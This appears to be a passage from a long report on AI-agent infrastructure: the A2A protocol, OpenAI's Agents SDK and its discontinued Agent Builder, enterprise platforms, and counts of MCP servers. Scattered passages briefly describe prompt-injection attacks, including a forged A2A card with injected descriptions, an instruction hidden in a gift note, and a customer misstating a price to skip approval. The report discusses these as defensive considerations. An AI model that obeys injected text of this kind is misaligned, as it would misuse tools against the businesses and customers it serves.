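The purchasing agent gets the address for the shop's requests from the card, which gives attackers a reason to forge it. Ghumare cites two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks described. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In the other, the card's descriptions contain a prompt injection, which enters the client's model along with the rest of the text.

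Signatures address the first attack. The supplier puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, and signs the result with a private key. The client rebuilds the same form and uses the supplier's public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed the address, the check fails.

A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. It identifies the supplier only if the shop has good reason to believe that the key is the supplier's. The signature can include a link to the public key, but a forger can sign a fake card and link to his own key. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", which overstates what they do unless the client gets its keys from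 a source it already trusts. Signing is also optional, and the specification only recommends that clients check signatures.

A signature also doesn't show that the agent is competent or safe. A supplier can promise accurate quotations in a signed card and still run an agent that gets the prices wrong. The signed card's description can contain a prompt injection. The supplier could also replace the model behind the agent's address without changing the card, and the signature would still be valid. The shop still has to decide whether to trust the agent with a $16,400 order.

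### What "support" means

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol competed with A2A until August 2025, when it merged into A2A. Agentic AI Foundation presents the merger as a sign that companies were settling on one standard. Builders at least no longer have to choose between the two protocols.

On 9 April 2026 the Linux Foundation announced that more than 150 organisations supported A2A, up from more than 50 a year earlier. A week later, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) cited "over 100 technology companies". Both figures could be right if many supporters are not technology companies, but neither announcement defines support.

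Much of the support for A2A that outsiders can verify consists of product features. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built A2A into their cloud platforms, and Microsoft (2026) says a few lines of code are enough to host an agent that other teams or outside partners can reach. These features make A2A easier to adopt but don't show that customers use it. Two products that support A2A may not work together if they use different versions. Corti's *A2A Protocol* documentation states that its API implements version 0.3, while Vectara's *A2A Protocol* pages describe functions for version 1.0. A client built for one version needs a compatibility layer to use an agent that supports only the other.

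There is less evidence of production use. The April announcement claimed active deployments of A2A in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but named none of the companies involved. In August, the Agentic AI Foundation named companies. Huawei has made A2A the standard way for Celia, the assistant in its phones' operating system, to connect to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is integrating with assistants from Huawei and other phone makers so that users can start messages and calls through them. Google and PayPal are extending A2A to shopping, with a separate protocol to authorize payments.

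Huawei's case is the most convincing of these, though the account comes from the foundation that hosts A2A and doesn't include the number of users or completed tasks. Unlike in the quotation example, one company, Huawei, controls the platform and chose the protocol for the apps on it. The WeChat and PayPal projects were still in progress when the foundation described them.

Agents that strangers can find seem to be rare. An anonymous field guide by theorydelta counted about 15 registered agents, all in one community directory, and confirmed only one live card at the standard web address. This evidence is weak, and a public search would miss private agents that companies share with known partners, but it fits with the lack of a standard catalogue. For now, the shop would probably learn of its supplier's agent from the supplier's sales staff.

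## What do the developers' agent SDKs do for an outside programmer?

MCP and A2A leave the harness to the builder. The leading developers' SDKs supply most of it as code that programmers install and run on their own machines. With OpenAI's Agents SDK, the refund shop can describe its agent in a few dozen lines of Python or TypeScript, and the library handles the loop, the tool calls and much of the record-keeping.

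### A triage agent and a refund specialist

In the SDK, an agent is a model with written instructions and a list of tools. The tutorial site Agent Foundry lists further settings, including the agent's name, the other agents that can take over from it, and the type of its final output. The pseudocode below sets up two agents for the shop. It follows the SDK's structure but simplifies the syntax.

```text
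tool look_up_order(order_number)
    return items, prices and delivery date from the shop's database

tool submit_refund_request(order_number, amount, reason)
    needs an employee's approval if amount > 50
    pay the customer

refund_agent = Agent(
    name:          "Refund specialist"
    instructions:  "Look up the order. If the complaint is valid, refund it."
    tools:         look_up_order, submit_refund_request
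)

triage_agent = Agent(
    name:          "Triage"
    instructions:  "Answer general questions. Hand refunds to the specialist."
    handoffs:      refund_agent
    guardrails:    block_suspicious_messages
)

session = Session("customer 4471")
result  = run(triage_agent, customer_message, session, max_turns: 10)
send result.final_output to the customer
```

The `run` command starts a loop of model calls and tool calls that continues until a model gives a final answer. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that if a model outputs a handoff, the SDK switches to the other agent and continues the loop.

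The complaint about the split sole takes four passes. On the first, the triage agent's model reads the message and hands it to the refund specialist. The specialist's model looks up the order on the second pass and requests an $84 refund on the third. The SDK then pauses the run because the amount is over $50. Once an employee approves, the SDK runs the shop's payment function, and on the fourth pass the model writes to the customer.

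A handoff changes the instructions and tools as well as the agent's name. In this example, the triage agent reads every incoming message but has no tool for making payments, so a customer who tricks it into a handoff still has to convince the specialist. The shop can also save money by giving each agent a different model. OpenAI suggests a smaller, faster model for triage and a more capable one for complex tasks.

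### When a run stops

According to the notes for the TypeScript version on the package site Yarn, the first message with no tool calls or handoffs counts as the final answer and ends the run when the programmer has not set an output type. With an output type, the loop continues until the model produces data in that format. The shop might ask for an order number, an amount and a decision, because its accounting software can read those fields more reliably than a sentence.

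The `max_turns` setting limits the number of passes. If the agent is still working after ten, the SDK stops the run and raises an error. This protects the shop from the endless loops that made AutoGPT expensive, but the SDK doesn't check whether the agent is making progress. A stuck agent can still use all ten passes, and a low limit can stop the run before the agent finishes handling a complicated but valid complaint.

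Guardrails can also end a run. If the shop's check flags a message as a likely prompt injection, the SDK raises an exception, and the programmer's code determines what the customer sees. The SDK provides a place to run checks, but the shop has to make them effective and put them where they are needed. Screening only the customer's first message will not catch an instruction hidden in a gift note that the order lookup returns later.

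When a run pauses for approval, OpenAI advises programmers to resume it from its saved state instead of starting a new one. Suppose the employee approves the $84 refund the next morning. If the shop's program resumes the saved run, it carries out the tool call that the employee saw. If it instead starts a new run with the message "approved", the model has to produce the refund request again and might get the amount wrong.

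### Remembering customers and recording runs

When the customer writes back two days later, the model has no access to the earlier conversation unless the program sends it. A session saves the conversation in storage that the shop controls and reloads it for the next run. Programmers can also manage the history in their own code, or leave it on OpenAI's servers and send only the new message with an identifier.

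OpenAI recommends sessions for lasting memory and for runs that wait for approval. Server-side storage is useful when several programs share a conversation. Combining the two carelessly can give the model the same text twice, so most applications should choose one method per conversation.

Tracing records the model calls, tool calls and handoffs in each run. If a customer complains that she never got her refund, the shop can check the trace to see whether the triage agent failed to hand her over or the specialist agent refused the refund. The trace may not show why the model refused.

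Altogether, the shop's programmers no longer have to write code that:

- repeats the model calls until the agent has finished;
- matches each tool call to a function, runs it and returns the result;
- changes the instructions and tools at a handoff;
- stops the run when a guardrail triggers or the agent reaches its turn limit;
- saves conversations and reloads them;
- pauses for an approval and resumes afterwards;
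- records what happened.

The programmer still has to write the payment function, the instructions and the guardrail's rule, test the agent, and host it. A basic agent loop is a short program, so the SDK saves little work on a demonstration. It saves more when the agent has to wait overnight for an approval or survive a restart, because homemade code can easily lose a conversation or pay someone twice in those situations.

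Some programs don't need the SDK. OpenAI's documentation for the Python version, *openai agents python*, recommends calling the Responses API directly for short tasks or when programmers want to control the loop themselves. One application can use both the SDK and direct calls. Agentpedia's unofficial *OpenAI Agents Python guide* advises against the SDK for builders who need a full graph state machine, a design in which the programmer lays out every permitted step and transition in advance. The guide relies on the documentation, public code and other people's comments rather than large tests of its own.

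### A computer for the agent to work on

An agent that reads folders of documents or writes code needs a workspace, which OpenAI added to the SDK on 15 April 2026. In OpenAI's sample program, an analyst agent gets a folder of a company's annual figures and instructions to answer only from those files, cite their names, and compare 2025's revenue, operating income and cash flow with 2024's. The shop could handle partial refunds on bundled items the same way, by putting the order and the price list in the folder.

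OpenAI calls the new harness "model-native", meaning that it runs tasks in the way that best suits OpenAI's models. It includes tools for editing files and running commands, like those in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It also supports MCP, skills and `AGENTS.md`, a file of custom instructions for an agent. OpenAI claims that this design makes agents more reliable on long and complex tasks, but its announcement contains no measurements. The health insurer Oscar Health, which tested the update, said it made one clinical-records task practical to automate after earlier approaches were too unreliable. That is one customer's account in a product announcement, and it doesn't separate the harness's effect from the model's.

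Programmers describe the workspace in a manifest, which lists the files to load, the folder for results and any cloud storage to connect, such as Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. The manifest also gives the model the locations of its inputs and outputs. The same manifest can work with different sandboxes, so the shop could develop its agent on a laptop and later run it with Cloudflare, Vercel or another supported provider.

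Long tasks can fail when a sandbox crashes or expires, so the SDK keeps the agent's state outside the sandbox and takes snapshots during the run. If the sandbox fails, the SDK can restore the state in a new one and continue from the last checkpoint.

But a snapshot can't undo what the agent did elsewhere. If the agent issued a refund after the last checkpoint, the resumed run might issue it again. The shop's payment code still has to reject a second refund on the same return, just as it did with MCP.

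Keeping the harness separate from the sandbox also helps protect credentials, as in Anthropic's redesign. OpenAI advises builders to assume that attackers will attempt prompt injection and data theft. But the separation doesn't stop an injected instruction from making the agent misuse a tool it is allowed to call.

The new features were available in Python first, with TypeScript to follow. OpenAI charges for them at its standard API prices.

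### Using other companies' models

Programmers can run OpenAI's SDK with another company's model by supplying their own connection to it or by using LiteLLM, software that gives many companies' models a common interface. The LiteLLM connection is an official extension of the SDK. LiteLLM's *OpenAI Agents SDK* includes a short program that runs an agent built with the SDK on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

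Some of the SDK's features work better with some models than with others. The SDK can call models through OpenAI's Responses API format or the older Chat Completions format, which support different features and tools, so OpenAI recommends using only one in each workflow. A builder who mixes them has to check that both support every feature the workflow needs.

| Feature | With another company's model |
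|---|---|
| Loop, handoffs and the shop's own tools | Work if the model can produce suitable tool calls |
| Sessions in the shop's own storage | Work, because the shop keeps the history |
| Final output in a fixed format | Depends on the provider; some can't enforce the exact format |
| OpenAI's hosted web search and file search | Many other providers don't support them |
| Loading tool definitions only when needed | Requires an OpenAI model through the Responses API |
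| Conversation history on OpenAI's servers | Requires OpenAI's own interfaces |

The refund agent uses mostly features from the first two rows, so the shop could change its model without rewriting much, though it would have to test the agent again. An agent that relies on OpenAI's file search would need a replacement for it. The April harness is harder to classify because a programmer may be able to connect another model to it. But OpenAI designed it around how its own models tend to behave, and another company's model may work less well with the same tools.

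### AgentKit, for building with less code

OpenAI launched AgentKit on 6 October 2025 as a set of products around the Responses API. Users could also preview a workflow on Agent Builder's canvas and keep earlier versions. OpenAI illustrated Agent Builder with a customer-service workflow much like the refund shop's. A guardrail screened the incoming message, an agent classified it, and an if/else block sent it to an agent for returns, customer retention or general information. Another guardrail checked for made-up claims before the workflow ended.

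In the SDK example, the triage agent's model chooses whether to hand over. On the canvas, a model still classified the message, but the if/else block then routed it by an ordinary rule. A shop could use the same kind of block to send every refund over $50 to an employee.

The other main components covered work around the workflow itself:

| Component | What it did |
|---|---|
| ChatKit | Put a chat window for an agent into a website or app |
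| Connector Registry | Gave administrators one place to manage data connections, such as Dropbox, Google Drive and MCP servers |
| Guardrails | Masked or flagged personal data and detected attempts to get round a model's restrictions |
| Evals | Tested agents against sets of examples and graded the records of their runs |

ChatKit and the new Evals features were available to all developers, Agent Builder was in beta, and the Connector Registry was only starting to reach some customers. Guardrails was open source, and programmers could use it without Agent Builder.

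Evals could help the shop find which part of its agent was failing. Its staff could collect 200 old complaints, mark the correct outcome for each and grade the agent's runs against those outcomes. Trace grading covered the agent's steps as well as its answer, so it could catch an agent that paid the right amount without checking the order. Evals could also test models from other companies.

The Japanese internet company LY Corporation reported building and running its first workflow with several agents in less than two hours. It said the canvas let engineers and subject experts work in one place. Like Ramp's figures, this is a customer's account from OpenAI's launch announcement. That time also doesn't include the testing a company would need before giving an agent access to its customers or its money.

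Agent Builder was closed source and used OpenAI's models, according to the AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder* entry. The researchers placed the design work at autonomy level 1, because the user controls the canvas directly, and the finished agents at around level 4, where the user mainly approves or rejects actions. They found guardrail and approval blocks in the product but no safety evaluations or outside tests of it.

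### The closure of Agent Builder

On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that Agent Builder and Evals would both close on 30 November. Its *Deprecations* page also listed reusable prompts, which are instructions that developers saved on its platform. ChatKit stayed, and the notices didn't cover the Connector Registry or the Guardrails library. Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026) put the notice period at about 180 days.

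Agent Builder shut down on 30 November 2026, as OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* states, and TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI spegne Agent Builder* reported the shutdown afterwards. The record for Evals is less complete. OpenAI had planned to block changes to users' existing tests from 31 October, and in mid-November it listed Evals as read-only and due to close on 30 November.

OpenAI recommends replacing Agent Builder with the Agents SDK for people who want to work in code, and with ChatGPT Workspace Agents for people who would rather describe a workflow in words. It recommends replacing Evals with Promptfoo, a separate testing tool, and advises developers who used saved prompts to move the text into their own programs.

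Before the closure, users could export each workflow as Python or TypeScript code for the Agents SDK. The developer Suraj Khaitan, cited by Infobae, warned that this code is only a starting point, because users have to set up credentials and connections again and retest the agent. The export also left out test cases stored in Evals. Anyone who missed the deadline has to rebuild the workflow from notes and any settings they kept.

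ChatKit remains, but many of its users had let OpenAI run the program behind the chat window through Agent Builder, and they now have to host that program themselves. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Deprecation notice*, a developer who had used this arrangement for several clients wrote that running the backend would make the tool "economically unviable". One post doesn't show how many users were in that position, but it does show that exporting the code could still leave a developer with the cost of running it.

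Workspace Agents are a closer match for people who don't program. A user describes a recurring task, and ChatGPT sets out the steps, connects tools and tests the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* describes them as tools for teams, which employees could initially use through ChatGPT and Slack. They are better suited to a shop that wants to help its staff review refunds than to one whose customers write through its website. They require a ChatGPT plan for businesses or education.

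OpenAI warns that workflows with fixed rules at their core may not transfer faithfully to a workspace agent. On the canvas, for example, an if/else block could apply the $50 limit every time. After the move, the shop has to check whether the new agent enforces the limit through a permission or only has an instruction to follow it, which a model can ignore.

OpenAI added another option after the June notice, releasing the Agents API in public beta on 10 September, according to its *Changelog*. The API runs the harness on OpenAI's servers, while the builder supplies the tools and chooses where any code runs. It still requires programming, and an exported workflow won't run on it directly. None of OpenAI's suggested routes replaces both the visual editor and the hosted chat backend for a non-programmer who had built a customer-facing agent on the canvas.

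### How Anthropic's and Google's kits compare

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) do much the same job as OpenAI's SDK. They differ in how open the code is, which models they support and whether the company uses the same harness in its own products.

| | OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Agent SDK | Google ADK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness of the code | Open source | Public library code; Claude Code itself was proprietary at the SDK's release | Open source |
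| Choice of model | OpenAI's by default; others through extensions | Claude by default; others through a LiteLLM proxy | Gemini and others, including through LiteLLM |
| Same harness as the company's own products | Codex's harness is available separately, through the Agents API | Yes, the harness of Claude Code | Google said at launch in 2025 that ADK powered agents in some of its products |

Open code lets programmers see how the harness handles their agent, fix faults and keep using a version after its developer stops maintaining it. They can do all of this with OpenAI's SDK and with ADK. With Anthropic's SDK, they can read the library that their program calls, but much of the work happens inside Claude Code, whose code is not open.

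All three kits can use other companies' models. Google's ADK documentation explains how to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through LiteLLM. For the Claude Agent SDK, the instructions come from LiteLLM itself, which offers a proxy that passes the agent's requests to another provider's model. LiteLLM says this works with any provider, which means the requests can get through but doesn't show how well another model performs in a harness that Anthropic built for Claude.

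Anthropic's SDK shares a harness with Claude Code, so if Anthropic's engineers fix a fault that interrupts long tasks in Claude Code, builders who use the SDK can get the fix too. OpenAI makes a similar offer with its Agents API, which *Introducing the Agents API* describes as using "the same harness and infrastructure behind Codex". The benefit is greatest for agents that work as Codex and Claude Code do, by reading files, running commands and checking the results, and is smaller for a refund agent with two tools, which uses little of the harness.

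## What can a company build on an enterprise agent platform?

A programmer who builds the refund agent with an SDK still has to host it, connect it to the shop's email and records, and set up a trigger to start it. An enterprise agent platform is a hosted service that handles this work, often through a web page that employees can use without programming. Most agents that companies build this way do office work. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several that OpenAI's staff made. One checks employees' software requests against a list of approved tools and files IT tickets, and another prepares parts of the month-end accounts.

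### What the platform adds to an SDK

Connectors are ready-made links to other software. Google's Workflow Builder, the no-code tool in its Gemini Enterprise platform, has them for 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Jira, according to Google Cloud's *Workflows overview*. Microsoft said in November 2025 that agents in its Copilot Studio could reach more than 1,400 systems. On a platform, an employee signs in to the application once and switches the connector on, whereas with an SDK the shop's programmer sets up each link and stores its credentials.

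In Gemini Enterprise, ordinary employees can build agents, but only with the data and tools that an administrator has provided (Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview* calls this centralized oversight). Employees can allow or block each search action separately, but a single switch for each connector covers all the actions that change data (write actions). If the refund agent needs to answer customers through Gmail, it therefore gets every write action that the Gmail connector supports.

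Platforms can also give an agent its own identity. Microsoft does this in Entra, its system for managing accounts, so that an administrator can set rules for an individual agent. Copilot Studio has automatically created an identity for every new agent since July 2026, according to Collab365's *Microsoft opens GitHub Copilot harness for Copilot Studio agents*.

An employee usually makes an agent by describing the job in ordinary language and correcting the draft the platform produces. In Workflow Builder, she can then refine the draft on a canvas much like the one in OpenAI's discontinued Agent Builder. She also chooses a trigger, the event that starts the agent. The platform logs each run and charges for it.

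Triggers can make an unattended agent expensive. In Copilot Studio, every message that a trigger sends to an agent counts towards the bill. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* gives the example of a trigger that fires every ten minutes, which comes to 144 messages a day, whether or not there is any work to do.

### From a complaint email to an unattended refund

Suppose the shop receives complaints by email, and its customer-service manager wants to build the refund agent in Gemini Enterprise. An administrator first enables Workflow Builder and connects Gmail. The manager then creates a workflow and chooses the trigger "When an email is received". Google Cloud advises builders to filter every trigger, so she limits hers to messages sent to the complaints address.

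She adds these steps below the trigger:

1. A Gemini model reads the email, compares it with the shop's returns policy, and outputs the order number and a decision in fixed fields.
2. The workflow calls `look_up_order` on the shop's MCP server, which returns the price.
3. A condition compares the price with $50.
4. If the price is over $50, the workflow asks an employee to approve the refund.
5. The workflow calls `submit_refund_request`, and a second model step emails the customer.

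The returns policy can stay in Google Drive. The model searches the file on each run, so a change to the policy applies to the next email.

The $50 condition is reliable only if the price it receives is correct. If the manager let the first step supply the price, a customer could write that her $84 shoes cost $49, and the workflow might skip the approval. Taking the price from the order database prevents this. The model still decides whether the complaint is valid, so it could accept a persuasive lie about a $30 pair of socks.

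To test the workflow, the manager loads some recent emails, picks one and runs a simulation that shows the output of each step. She should connect a test copy of the refund server first. An email she sends to herself doesn't set off the "received" event, so if she tests the trigger that way, she might wrongly conclude that it is broken.

Once she turns the workflow on, Google's software checks the inbox at intervals, and new emails can take up to ten minutes to appear. If the customer with the split sole writes at two in the morning, the workflow looks up her order and then waits for an employee to approve the $84. The customer with the socks could get his money back before anyone at the shop wakes up.

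The platform lists each run's date, trigger and status, but somebody at the shop has to check the list. If an administrator disconnects Gmail, the trigger pauses and Google doesn't notify the manager. Complaints could then go unanswered for days while everyone assumes the agent is answering them. The manager also can't manually retry a run that failed because the connector couldn't fetch its data.

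The same agent would need more work on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists a schedule, a Slack message and an API call as ways to start a workspace agent without opening ChatGPT. It doesn't list an incoming email, so the shop would need other software to watch the inbox and call the API.

By default, workspace agents also ask for approval before changing data in a connected app. An overnight run would stop at the first outgoing email unless the builder had changed that setting. She can turn approvals off for an app or, in some apps, set them for individual actions. She can also describe a constraint in words, such as sending email only to addresses at one company, and review the rule the platform generates from it. These constraints limit what the agent can ask an app to do but don't filter the data the app returns.

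### Whose account does the agent use?

An agent that runs unattended has no user present to log in, so it relies on an account that somebody connected earlier. Copilot Studio's triggers originally ran only on the credentials of the person who built the agent, and the agent's actions had to use the same credentials to work unattended. Microsoft warns that other people may then reach data or perform actions through the builder's account. If the shop's finance manager built the refund agent and connected her own files, a support worker might be able to use it to read documents that he can't open himself.

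Microsoft planned to start a public preview on 30 July 2026 of triggers that run on the end user's credentials, according to a company notice reposted by the IT firm itelio. These triggers suit an agent that sorts each employee's mail. They help the refund agent less, because the shop's customers have no accounts on the shop's internal systems.

OpenAI lets the builder choose whether an agent acts through the user's account or its own. If the agent has its own, OpenAI recommends a service account (one created for a program instead of a person) that can access only what the agent needs. An agent in Slack has to use shared connections. If a builder connects her personal account anyway, colleagues in the channel may be able to act through it.

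Anthropic focuses on keeping credentials secret from the agent. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the sandbox holds only a placeholder for each key. The platform attaches the real key when a request leaves for a domain the builder has approved.

### The main platforms in late 2026

| Platform | Models | Protocols | Who can build | Where the agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
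| OpenAI Workspace Agents | OpenAI's | MCP | Employees with permission | OpenAI's cloud |
| Google Gemini Enterprise (Workflow Builder) | Gemini | MCP | Employees, within administrators' limits | Google's cloud |
| Claude Managed Agents | Claude | MCP | Programmers with an API account | Anthropic's cloud, with the option of a sandbox on the customer's infrastructure |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | GPT and Claude; Grok and Mistral as experimental options | MCP and A2A | Employees and programmers | Microsoft's cloud |

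The Google row covers only the no-code tool. Google has a separate platform for developers, and Google Cloud slides from October 2025 show other companies' models and A2A on that platform.

Two other large platforms serve different customers. Amazon introduced Bedrock AgentCore in 2025 as a set of hosting services for programmers, who bring their own framework and choose the model. Salesforce's Agentforce has a visual builder and is aimed at companies that already keep their customer records in Salesforce.

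Copilot Studio has the widest choice of models in the table. In mid-2026 its default was still GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released in April 2025. Microsoft also offered Claude Opus 4.6 for production use and GPT-5.5 as an experimental model. It listed Grok 4.1 Fast too, but warned that the model had done worse than others in its safety evaluations and advised customers not to use it in production.

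Choosing a model can also affect where a company's data goes. For customers outside the United States, Microsoft may process data for Claude models in another region if an administrator permits it. European customers could use GPT-5 Chat without allowing this.

Claude Managed Agents supports newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. But Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service for people who can program, and it is still in beta. Because the service stores conversations and files so that an agent can resume its work, Anthropic doesn't offer it with zero data retention or under the agreement that US health-care companies need for patient data.

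These differences make it hard to say how capable a typical enterprise agent is. A company may have access to the latest Claude model on one platform while its employees build agents on another, where the default model is more than a year old.

#### Agents that write code and operate other programs

OpenAI runs its workspace agents on Codex, its programming tool, and Microsoft has added the harness of its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, to Copilot Studio. An office worker's agent can therefore do things that a simple workflow can't, such as write code to analyse a spreadsheet or, in Microsoft's case, produce a Word or PowerPoint file.

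Copilot Studio agents can also operate a browser or desktop program by controlling the screen, a feature that became generally available in May 2026 (Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio*). If the shop's warehouse ran an old stock program with no API, an agent could operate it this way, and the employee would not have to wait for a programmer to build a connection.

Longer jobs are still harder for agents. Microsoft advises builders to have an agent call fewer than 15 actions or topics in a row, because complex agents can be unreliable over long sequences. The refund workflow is well below that number, but a full month-end close might not be.

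#### Who gets to build

Rippling, which sells software for managing staff, told OpenAI that one of its sales consultants built, evaluated and improved an agent without an engineering team. The agent researches potential customers, summarises sales calls and posts briefs in Slack. Rippling said this work had taken its sales representatives five to six hours a week. The account comes from OpenAI's launch announcement and describes one employee at a software company, but it shows that someone outside engineering could build a useful agent.

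Employees at other companies may know how to build agents but lack permission. OpenAI turned workspace agents off by default in Enterprise workspaces at launch. Administrators can grant separate permissions to run agents, build them and publish them to colleagues. Microsoft's customers can block event triggers or outside models. The number of people who can build agents on these platforms therefore depends partly on each company's IT department.

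### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues independently described such platforms as they stood on 31 December 2025. They selected 30 products from 95 candidates and looked for 45 pieces of information about each, such as its price and emergency stop. They used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies, and ran no experiments on the agents. Each company had four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers could not find 227 of the 1,350 pieces of information.

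The selection favors large companies. A product could qualify if it had heavy search traffic or was popular on GitHub, if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or if its developer belonged to certain AI safety and transparency initiatives. The researchers also excluded programming frameworks and agents that do only one kind of work. The results therefore describe the best-known general products and may not hold for smaller ones.

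Thirteen of the 30 products are enterprise platforms, and eight of those have a visual canvas for designing agents. These include Copilot Studio, Gemini Enterprise, Agentforce and n8n, a German automation tool. Eight of the 13 also act through connections to customer databases, for example by updating a client's record. Nine of the 30 products let users choose among models from different companies, a feature Staufer and colleagues describe as typical of enterprise products. All six products that support A2A are enterprise platforms.

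The Index gives enterprise platforms two autonomy ratings, one for designing an agent and one for running it. The scale goes up to level 5, where the user only observes.

Customers of HubSpot, which sells customer-database and marketing software, make Breeze agents by filling in the fields of a template. Staufer and colleagues place this step at autonomy levels 1 to 3, since a person decides what the agent will do, but an agent that the customer sets to start whenever a record changes runs at level 5. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. The researchers found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent during a run.

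An agent with a small, narrowly defined job can still be rated level 5. The shop's workflow reaches level 5 when it refunds the socks, even though the manager fixed the order of its steps in advance. The agent in the HubSpot case mostly works on internal databases and company tools, which limits the harm it can do outside the company.

Mistakes take longer to catch when a workflow runs unattended. If the manager types $500 instead of $50 when setting the condition, the workflow applies the wrong limit to every complaint until somebody notices.

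The ratings also apply to the most capable agent a customer could readily configure. They show that a business user can set up an agent to run without supervision, but not how many users do this. A HubSpot customer who leaves the default approvals on has a much less autonomous agent than the one rated in the Index.

### How widely have companies deployed agents?

Microsoft said at its Ignite conference in November 2026 that its Agent 365 platform had more than 50 million agents (Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026)). Agent 365 is a console for monitoring and controlling agents, including ones from Microsoft's partners (Help Net Security's *Microsoft turns Copilot Studio into an AI agent control center* (2026)). The total therefore isn't limited to agents that customers built, and some of the agents counted may run constantly while others sit unused. Google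 gave no figure, but Maryam Gholami, a product director for Gemini Enterprise, said companies had moved from pilots to full-scale deployments, according to TechRadar.

The McKinsey survey that Staufer and colleagues cite cannot test either claim because it was done too early, in mid-2025, and its 62% figure includes organisations that were only experimenting with agents.

Neither claim shows whether the agents are worth their cost. Dinheiro Vivo's *Copilot ganha 'mãos' no Windows e Microsoft aperta controlo financeiro* (2026) reported from Ignite that the challenge for companies had shifted from trying AI to justifying what they spend on it. At the event, Microsoft launched Agent 365 Business Analytics, which is meant to identify what drives a company's AI costs and connect them to business results. That connection may be hard to find, because agents can save time without affecting the company's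 accounts, as when a sales representative spends five saved hours on other work.

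## Who builds with this infrastructure, and what do they build?

Nobody knows how many agents are run by outside builders, because many run on private computers and company servers. Researchers have instead used public data on MCP servers, their code and how often people download it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that builders published between November 2024, when Anthropic released MCP, and February 2026. Stein works at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

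### Why a server isn't an agent and a download isn't a tool call

The refund shop's order server isn't an agent, because it has no model and no loop. If the shop connects the server to its refund agent, purchasing agent and staff assistant, a researcher who finds the code counts one server, although three agents use it. The count is the same if the shop publishes the code and nobody ever connects the server. If the programmers had left the order lookup in the refund agent's own code, that agent would not appear in the data at all.

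Downloads are an even weaker measure of use. Builders who want to run someone else's MCP server on their own machine usually install it from a package registry, a public library of code. The main registries are NPM, for JavaScript and TypeScript, and PyPI, for Python. A registry counts installations but not the tool calls an installed server then answers, which could be ten thousand or none. A remote server can answer millions of calls without its users downloading anything.

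Stein found download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in the study. These figures leave out remote servers, private copies and the ready-made connectors in chatbots such as Claude, so Stein warns that they may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

### How many servers are there?

Stein started with 73,338 possible servers from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein removed duplicates and any project without a single star (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"), then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check that each remaining entry was a real server. Entries also had to describe their tools clearly, which left 19,388 servers.

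*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) searched GitHub in June 2026 for 24 phrases such as "mcp server" and found 148,919 different repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). About 131,700 of them contained code and had been active since the start of 2025. The study kept only those with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits (saved changes to the code), which left 33,319, about a quarter of the active repositories. Some of the excluded projects may be useful to their owners, since a working refund server, for example, could easily have one author, 20 commits and no stars.

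Two later datasets are larger. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) combined listings from 17 online marketplaces and found 124,267 different projects with available source code. It extracted 1,328,233 tools from the code rather than the documentation. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) searched directories, package registries and code, and listed 78,302 candidate servers.

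| Study | Data up to | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | February 2026 | Servers with at least one star and documented tools | 19,388 servers, 177,436 tools |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | June 2026 | GitHub repositories related to MCP, with signs of interest or sustained work | 33,319 repositories |
| Tounoussi and colleagues | June 2026 | Candidate servers, including some false matches | 78,302 servers |
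| Tang and colleagues | 2026 | Marketplace projects with available code, however popular | 124,267 servers, 1,328,233 tools |

The filters probably account for most of the difference between 19,388 and 124,267, though the later studies also had more time for new servers to appear. The larger figure is better for estimating how many people have tried to build a server, and the smaller for estimating how many servers other people have noticed.

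All of the evidence points to fast growth. In Stein's data, the number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Chidambaram and colleagues found that new repositories arrived in two waves. Monthly additions rose from 1,163 in February 2025 to 2,144 in April, then stayed between about 1,200 and 1,800 for the rest of the year, before rising again to a peak of 4,026 in March 2026. The first half of 2026 accounts for 49.5% of the dataset. The apparent decline after March may not be real, because newer projects had less time to collect stars and commits.

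The second wave began soon after Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, but Chidambaram and colleagues do not claim that the donation caused it. Coding agents are at least as plausible a cause, because they make MCP servers much quicker to write.

### Coding agents now help write most new servers

Stein looked for signs of AI help in the first month of each project's history, such as a `CLAUDE.md` settings file or the signature that some coding agents add to their changes. The share of new servers with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code helped with 69% of the AI-assisted servers.

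The true share is probably higher, because the method misses programmers who copy code from a chat window. In a check of 197 repositories, it identified only 24 of the 85 whose documentation a commercial detector judged to be AI-written. But missing these programmers may exaggerate the increase. If a programmer switched from copying code from ChatGPT to using Claude Code, her next server would count as newly AI-assisted even though she had used AI all along.

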